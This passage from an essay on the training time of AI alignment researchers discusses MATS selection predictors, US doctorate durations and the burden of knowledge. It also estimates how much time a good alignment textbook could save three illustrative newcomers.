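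A separate page on MATS fellows' later publications has slightly more encouraging results. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, a model based on their applications would pick the right one 72 to 78 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. But the writer tested the model on the same people used to build it, which makes it look better than it is, and for one cohort the plausible range ran from 54 to 94 percent. In the two most recent cohorts, an applicant's earlier publications were the best predictor.

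If these results hold up, newcomers should spend more of their practice time finishing research than preparing for timed coding tests. Listing many AI safety activities may not help much either. The MATS analysis suggests that a checklist of them contributed little to selection, and proposes asking how deeply applicants engaged with the subject. This applies only to people who were already good enough to get in, so a beginner like Carla still needs to learn to program.

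### Fields with textbooks

Becoming a researcher takes a long time in any field, so newcomers spend only part of their time on alignment literature because it is new and scattered. Doctorates give a rough idea of how long training takes where the basics are well organised. People who received US science and engineering doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.6 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The medians for individual fields ranged only from 4.9 to 6.0 years.

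Even with good textbooks, students evidently don't become independent researchers quickly. Most of the fields in these figures have had good textbooks for decades, and their students still take about as long as Gleave and colleagues allow for becoming a research lead in AI safety. The comparison is loose, because doctoral students may also teach or wait for equipment, and some stay for as long as their funding lasts.

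Mathematicians took a median of 6.0 years from the start of graduate school, a year less than computer scientists. Eighty-one percent of the mathematicians had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field, compared with 38 percent of the computer scientists. This may explain the difference better than textbooks do, because people who change subject have more to learn. Many alignment researchers also come from other subjects, and would have this extra learning to do even if the field had an excellent textbook.

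The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that this kind of learning takes longer with every generation. *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (2024) summarises his argument that as knowledge grows, new researchers have more to study, so they specialise more narrowly. They then work in larger teams to fill the gaps in what each of them knows. The evidence includes a rise in the age at which inventors receive their first patent. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) starts from the same account and adds that generative AI is changing how researchers deal with the problem.

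Doctorates, however, lengthened only until the 1990s and then became shorter. In figures from NCSES, the median time from starting graduate school to a doctorate in any field rose from 7.3 years in 1974 to 8.7 in 1989 and 1994, but was back to 7.3 by 2024. In computer science it rose from 6.5 years in 1979 to 8.2 in 1999, then fell to 7.0. There was no less science to learn after the 1990s, so students may have specialised more, as Jones's argument predicts, or universities may have pushed them to finish sooner. Some of the extra training may also take place after the doctorate, which these figures don't cover.

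In a young field such as alignment, newcomers have fewer established results to learn than in physics, but fewer people have organised those results for them. They would learn the field faster if every important idea had a clear explanation in an obvious place, instead of being scattered or poorly explained. As the field grows, learning the ideas themselves will probably take longer, but good textbooks could reduce the extra time newcomers spend finding and deciphering them.

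Nobody has measured the extra time, but the three invented newcomers illustrate how large it could be. If a good textbook halved the time they spend on alignment literature, Carla would save 75 to 173 hours, or two to four weeks of full-time work, which is 5 to 11 percent of her path. Daniel would save the same number of hours, which is 8 to 19 percent of his. Elif would save 175 to 256 hours, or 15 to 22 percent. Better writing would therefore help conceptual researchers most, while a beginner would still spend most of the path learning and practising technical skills.

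Even this may underestimate the time lost, because scattered writing can waste time that nobody would record as reading. The 2022 survey respondent who wanted to find old ideas under different names expected this to save a lot of thinking time. If Elif spends 50 hours developing an idea and then finds that someone published it years ago in other words, she will remember those hours as original research. She will have had some practice, but a better-organised literature might have let her practise on a new idea.

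A small trial could measure part of this extra time. Researchers could recruit newcomers who hadn't studied a particular alignment topic, give half of them a well-edited introduction to it, and leave the others to find and read the original posts and papers. They would then record how long each person took to pass the same test. The difference between the groups would measure how much time the introduction saved people in finding and digesting the material, but not the time people later lose by repeating old ideas.
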